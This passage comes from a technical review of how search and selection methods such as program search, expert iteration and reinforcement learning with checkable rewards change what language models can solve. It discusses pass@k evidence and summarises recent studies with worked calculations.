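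By contrast, the study that added research reports that improvements often came in sudden jumps. Liu and colleagues describe a task of assigning AI models to processors, where refining a simple rule soon stopped helping and further progress required treating the task as a bin-packing problem. Their system, which changes its search strategy when progress stalls, scored 30.52 on this task, compared with 26.26 for the best of the other AI systems and 21.89 for the best human design. Even this jump was to bin packing, a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades.

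The trajectory study gives some support to both sides. Many modest steps can add up to a large change, as the argument requires, but the steps come from what the model readily proposes, which is the reply's point. The study can't show how strange the final solutions were, because it measures novelty against earlier solutions in the same run and not against human work.

### A theory of generation, mutation and recombination

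Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) model these systems mathematically in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*. At each step, a search can generate a new solution, mutate an existing one, or recombine several. Each operation uses up part of a budget, and they study how good the best solution can be for a given total budget.

In their simplest example, a solution is a number, and larger is better. Fresh solutions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns a solution x into μx plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If μ is 0.9, a solution of 10 becomes 9 on average, so revision loses a tenth of the lead. With generation and mutation alone, the result depends on

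α = min{1, (1 − μ)/σ}

| Average effect of revision | α | Best solution after n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loses part of the lead (μ below 1) | Positive | About √(2 log n) / α |
| Keeps the lead (μ = 1) | Zero | Grows in proportion to n |
| Extends the lead (μ above 1) | Negative | Grows exponentially with n |

Recombination follows the same rule, with the combined weight of the two parents in place of μ. When α is 1, the search does no better than best-of-n. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, α is 0.1, so the best solution is eventually about ten times as large as with best-of-n. It still grows extremely slowly with n.

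This makes the dispute about a generator's pull towards convention more precise. A language model that tends to turn an excellent, unusual draft back into an ordinary one has a μ below 1, so repeated selection improves on a single round by only a constant factor. If the model preserves what is good in the draft, the gain can be enormous. Real tasks usually have a highest possible score, so this growth can last for only part of a search.

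Brandenberger and colleagues also construct one problem in which a search needs all three operations to come close to the best possible result, and another in which it has to keep many different solutions. In the second, the search must find a hidden string of n bits from equations, each of which gives whether the number of ones in a certain group of bits is odd or even. A search that can store w equations at a time needs on the order of w + 2^(n − w) steps. For 30 bits, that is a few dozen steps if the search can store 30 equations, but around a million if it can store 10.

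The proof covers every possible strategy, but only for this problem. On their ordinary tasks, Zhang and colleagues found fewer improvements when good solutions were spread over many regions. The proof therefore shows that variety can be necessary, but it doesn't show that a typical program search needs more of it.

### How the starting point affects the search

Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the quality of early solutions predicted how well a run would end, and was a more consistent influence than variety. As their loops ran, new proposals became more and more alike, which the researchers call mode collapse. They tried to prevent this by rejecting proposals that were too similar to stored ones, and they also tested three established systems designed to maintain variety, but neither approach reliably improved the results.

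They therefore spent part of the budget on parallel edits of the starting solution, stopped when further edits brought little improvement, and started the loop from the best ones. This raised the performance of the three established systems by 2 to 21 percent with the same total budget.

This finding supports the reply. The first stage is a single round of selection among the model's ordinary revisions, and later rounds didn't reliably make up for a bad start. A strange approach that needs many revisions before it works well is at a disadvantage in such a system, because the loop will probably have used up its budget on a familiar approach that scored better at the start.

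## Training the generator on its selected outputs

Best-of-n and program search leave the generator's parameters fixed, but developers can train the generator on the selected outputs. The trained generator then produces similar outputs without a scorer, even on problems where no selection has taken place.

### Expert iteration

The simplest way to do this is expert iteration, which repeats three steps.

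1. The generator makes many proposals for each problem in a collection.
2. The scorer picks the best ones.
3. The developers train the generator to imitate these winners, just as they first trained it to imitate human text.

AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way from the moves that its search had chosen.

Suppose each round keeps the best of n proposals and the generator learns to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly. If a share F of the original proposals scores below some level, a share F^n of the winners does. The next round selects from proposals like these winners, so the share falls to F^(n²). After k rounds it is F^(n^k), the same as for the best of n^k original proposals. Three rounds with n = 100 would make a single draw from the retrained generator as good as the best of a million draws from the original.

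A generator that perfectly imitates its selected outputs can't produce any output that it couldn't produce before. If the scorer only gives a pass or fail, the generator produces only passing answers to a problem after one round of perfect imitation, so further rounds on that problem change nothing. Any further progress has to come from problems that the generator doesn't yet solve.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

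Expert iteration learns only from successful attempts, while reinforcement learning also makes failed ones less likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a checker that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A popular algorithm called GRPO draws a group of answers to the same problem and compares each with the others. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the quantity it uses for each answer:

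advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A rare correct answer has a large advantage, so training reinforces it strongly. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4.

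If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. This happens more than 99 percent of the time on a problem that the generator solves once in 1,000 attempts. Training by selection has the same difficulty as best-of-n, because it can't reinforce an answer that never appears in the sample.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this kind of reward an outcome reward because it arrives only when the answer is complete. The reward doesn't identify which steps led to success, so a useless habit that happens to appear in several correct answers can become more common along with the useful steps.

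### The ideal result of one update

Developers often use the same KL penalty, of strength β, as in preference training. Here it limits divergence from the base model, meaning the generator before this training. If P(y) is the base probability of an answer y and r(y) its reward, the ideal new probability is

P*(y) = P(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best choice, take any other distribution Q. Rearranging the definition of P* gives

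average reward under Q − β × D(Q‖P) = β log Z − β × D(Q‖P*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q, and the second is zero only when Q equals P*.

With β = 0.1, the ideal update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If 1 percent of the base model's answers are correct, their share rises to 99.6 percent. If one in a million is correct, the share rises to only about 2 percent. If none are, it stays at zero, because the update can't give probability to an answer that had none.

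As in preference training, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so if 1 in 1,000 correct answers uses a strange method before the update, 1 in 1,000 still does afterward. Repeating the ideal update doesn't change this, because k updates multiply each probability by e^(k × r/β) before normalization, just as one update with a smaller penalty would.

### Why real training differs from exact reweighting

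Real training uses limited samples, and each update changes parameters that the model also uses on every other problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses both effects in a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out.

They show that without a KL penalty, this model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. A common strategy appears in more samples, so it gets more reinforcement. Because the probabilities must add up to one, rarer strategies that work equally well become less likely. This makes the generator more conventional when a familiar method and a strange one both succeed.

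The shared parameters can have the opposite effect on new problems. In the simplified model, each training problem overlaps with the new one to some degree, and training multiplies the odds of one strategy against another on each training problem by some factor. The odds on the new problem are multiplied by the product of these factors, each raised to the power of its problem's overlap.

Suppose training multiplies the odds of strategy A over strategy B by ten on each of 100 problems, and each has an overlap of 0.1 with a new problem. The odds on the new problem then rise by a factor of 10^(100 × 0.1), or ten billion. A best-of-n system might need billions of draws to find strategy A on that problem, while the retrained generator could produce it at once, even though training has not changed its support.

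Training the generator on its selected outputs partly answers the practical version of the argument that selection cannot exceed what the generator can express. Training can reinforce a strategy only after the generator has used it successfully on some training problem. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that new ones would arise. New strategies could more plausibly come from combining steps, since easier problems can reward several steps separately before a harder problem requires them together.

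### Pass@k and the dispute about range

Researchers use pass@k to test whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem 2 percent of the time, while its trained version solves half of them 60 percent of the time and the rest never. The trained model wins at one attempt, by 30 percent to 2. At 256 attempts, the base model wins by 99 percent to 50.

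*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The mathematical tests covered base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

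An ideal update could not cause such a reversal on its training problems, because it never lowers the chance of a correct answer. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues also found more test problems that the trained model never solved. These results support the view that real training discards some rare successes.

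Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid argument for five of six problems. The programming results showed the same reversal, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

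The claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models is less well supported. It relies partly on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is per word to a given model. The trained model's answers were quite predictable to the base model, but the test used only two problems.

Perplexity can also hide the choices that matter most. Suppose that in a 1,000-word answer, 990 words each have a probability of 0.9 and the other ten each have a probability of one in 1,000. The answer's perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if every word had a probability of 0.9. Yet the ten unlikely choices together have a probability of one in 10^30, so the base model would almost never make all of them.

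### How many choices training changes

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared which token a base model and its trained version preferred at each position in answers written by the base model. Across four pairs of small Qwen models, the preferences differed at about 1 to 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five, and on average it was roughly the second most likely. Most of the differences occurred where the base model was uncertain how to continue.

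With the trained model's preferred tokens inserted at these positions, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy. This was almost guaranteed, because neither model sampled at random, so using the trained model's token wherever the two differ reproduces the trained model's answer. Random substitutions at the same positions didn't help, which is more informative.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a less predictable version on 120 AIME problems. Their hybrid used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 4 percent of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. With Qwen3-4B, single-attempt accuracy was 10.0 percent for the base model, 19.3 percent for the trained model and 18.4 percent for the hybrid. Using the trained model's choices at those positions therefore recovered about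 90 percent of the gain.

The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35 percent of the gain. The trained model's later choices contributed more, but no simple rule reproduced them. It often used the word "Wait", for example, but placement evidently mattered more than frequency, because forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions that seemed suitable reduced its accuracy to 4.5 percent.

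A separate run with many more samples shows what happened to the range of problems each system could solve. The figures are percentages.

| System | Qwen3-4B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-4B, 256 attempts | Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 61.6 | 19.8 | 68.3 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 61.4 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 67.5 | 27.2 | 72.5 |

The smaller trained model lost its advantage over the base model by 256 attempts, but the hybrid kept most of the trained model's gain at one attempt and solved more problems at 256. For Qwen3-4B, the hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Learning better choices and losing variety are therefore at least partly separate effects. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that training creates reasoning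 the base model could not produce.

Training promotes familiar tokens, but familiar steps can add up to an unfamiliar solution, as in the sorting program. Even 2 percent of a 5,000-token answer is 100 tokens, and each of them affects everything the model writes afterwards.

### Problems beyond the base model's reach

A more direct test is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model can't. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school-level word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. The test is lenient because these problems were not close to the limit of the base model's ability. It was already correct in 23.5 percent of single attempts.

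In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format the checker required. Changes inside the model were concentrated in a few features, mostly related to layout and the boundaries between steps. These results give no sign that short training built a new goal-directed search, although the study wasn't designed to detect one. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 even when answers were scored without regard to formatting. Longer training therefore improved the reasoning too, but the increase doesn't show whether the model had previously been unable to solve the newly solved problems.

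*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 181 problems, each of which at least one open model with up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Every base model failed on 41 of them. The researchers kept only problems where at least one of two stronger models reproduced the known answer. A trained model's expansion rate is the share of its base model's unsolved problems that it can solve in the same number of attempts. The researchers tested several models trained by reinforcement learning and concluded that the training had not substantially widened the range of problems they could solve.

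A positive expansion rate can overstate the effect of training. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60 percent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Without any training, it would still have a 40 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts. Sampling the base model again would show how much of the apparent expansion is luck.

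Some results suggest that training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a reasoning task. The share of problems it solved rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt per problem, and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. The training contained no BoxNet problems, so the improvement must have carried over from mathematics. On most mathematical benchmarks, however, the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models at 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark, so the effect depends on both the training data and the test.

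### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues widened the range more consistently by adding solutions from outside the model. They sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find the problems at or just beyond the model's limit, then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the process three times.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. That 0.5-point average combines large changes in both directions. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, but lowered a Llama model's score on another benchmark from 73.6 to 55.4 percent.

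The five base models had 538 unsolved cases between them, and the teacher-assisted versions solved 226 of these. Some of these gains could be luck from sampling again, but luck would also turn a similar number of solved cases into unsolved ones. The reported totals imply that only 38 solved cases became unsolved, so most of the improvement is probably real.

This result shows that a few outside examples can make many other problems accessible to later selection. It is not evidence that selection alone widens the model's range, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had failed to find. The main comparison also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of choosing suitable problems.

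In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small Qwen model knew for an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Some problems asked for the result of several operations, and others asked for the starting number. They taught the model to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, then trained it on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

Models that knew both strategies learned which one suited each type of problem and reached at least 95 percent accuracy, while those that knew only one levelled off at about 50 to 60 percent. Training made existing strategies more reliable on longer problems, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed no new ones. This is good evidence for the reply in a setting where they could check what the model had learned beforehand. The result may not apply where a useful strategy can develop gradually from partial successes.

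### Whether the methods become less human

Pass@k measures whether a model finds correct answers, not how it finds them. A trained model could solve the same problems by strange methods with the same score, or solve new problems by conventional methods.

Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B before mathematical training and another 16 after it, then used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

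These strategies may not have been new to the base model. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, 44 percent of 16-answer samples would not include it. In one programming example, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a standard technique that repeatedly halves the range to search. Training made a less common choice usual, but a human programmer would recognise binary search. To measure strangeness in the sense of the generate-and-test argument, researchers would have to compare the strategies with human solutions as well as with the base model's.

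### Larger training runs

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics for a few hundred to a few thousand updates. Longer training on more varied tasks gives a model more chances to carry strategies from one task to another and combine them, but also more time to lose variety. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually overtake the base model when both get many attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and others, 2025), which reported that prolonged training broadens the range of problems a model can solve.

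According to Yue and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek observed similar trends in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, but for only one model and two mathematics benchmarks. Between them, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-Mini solved every problem that Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept for MATH-Beyond, but without the corresponding base models to compare them with, one can't tell how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.
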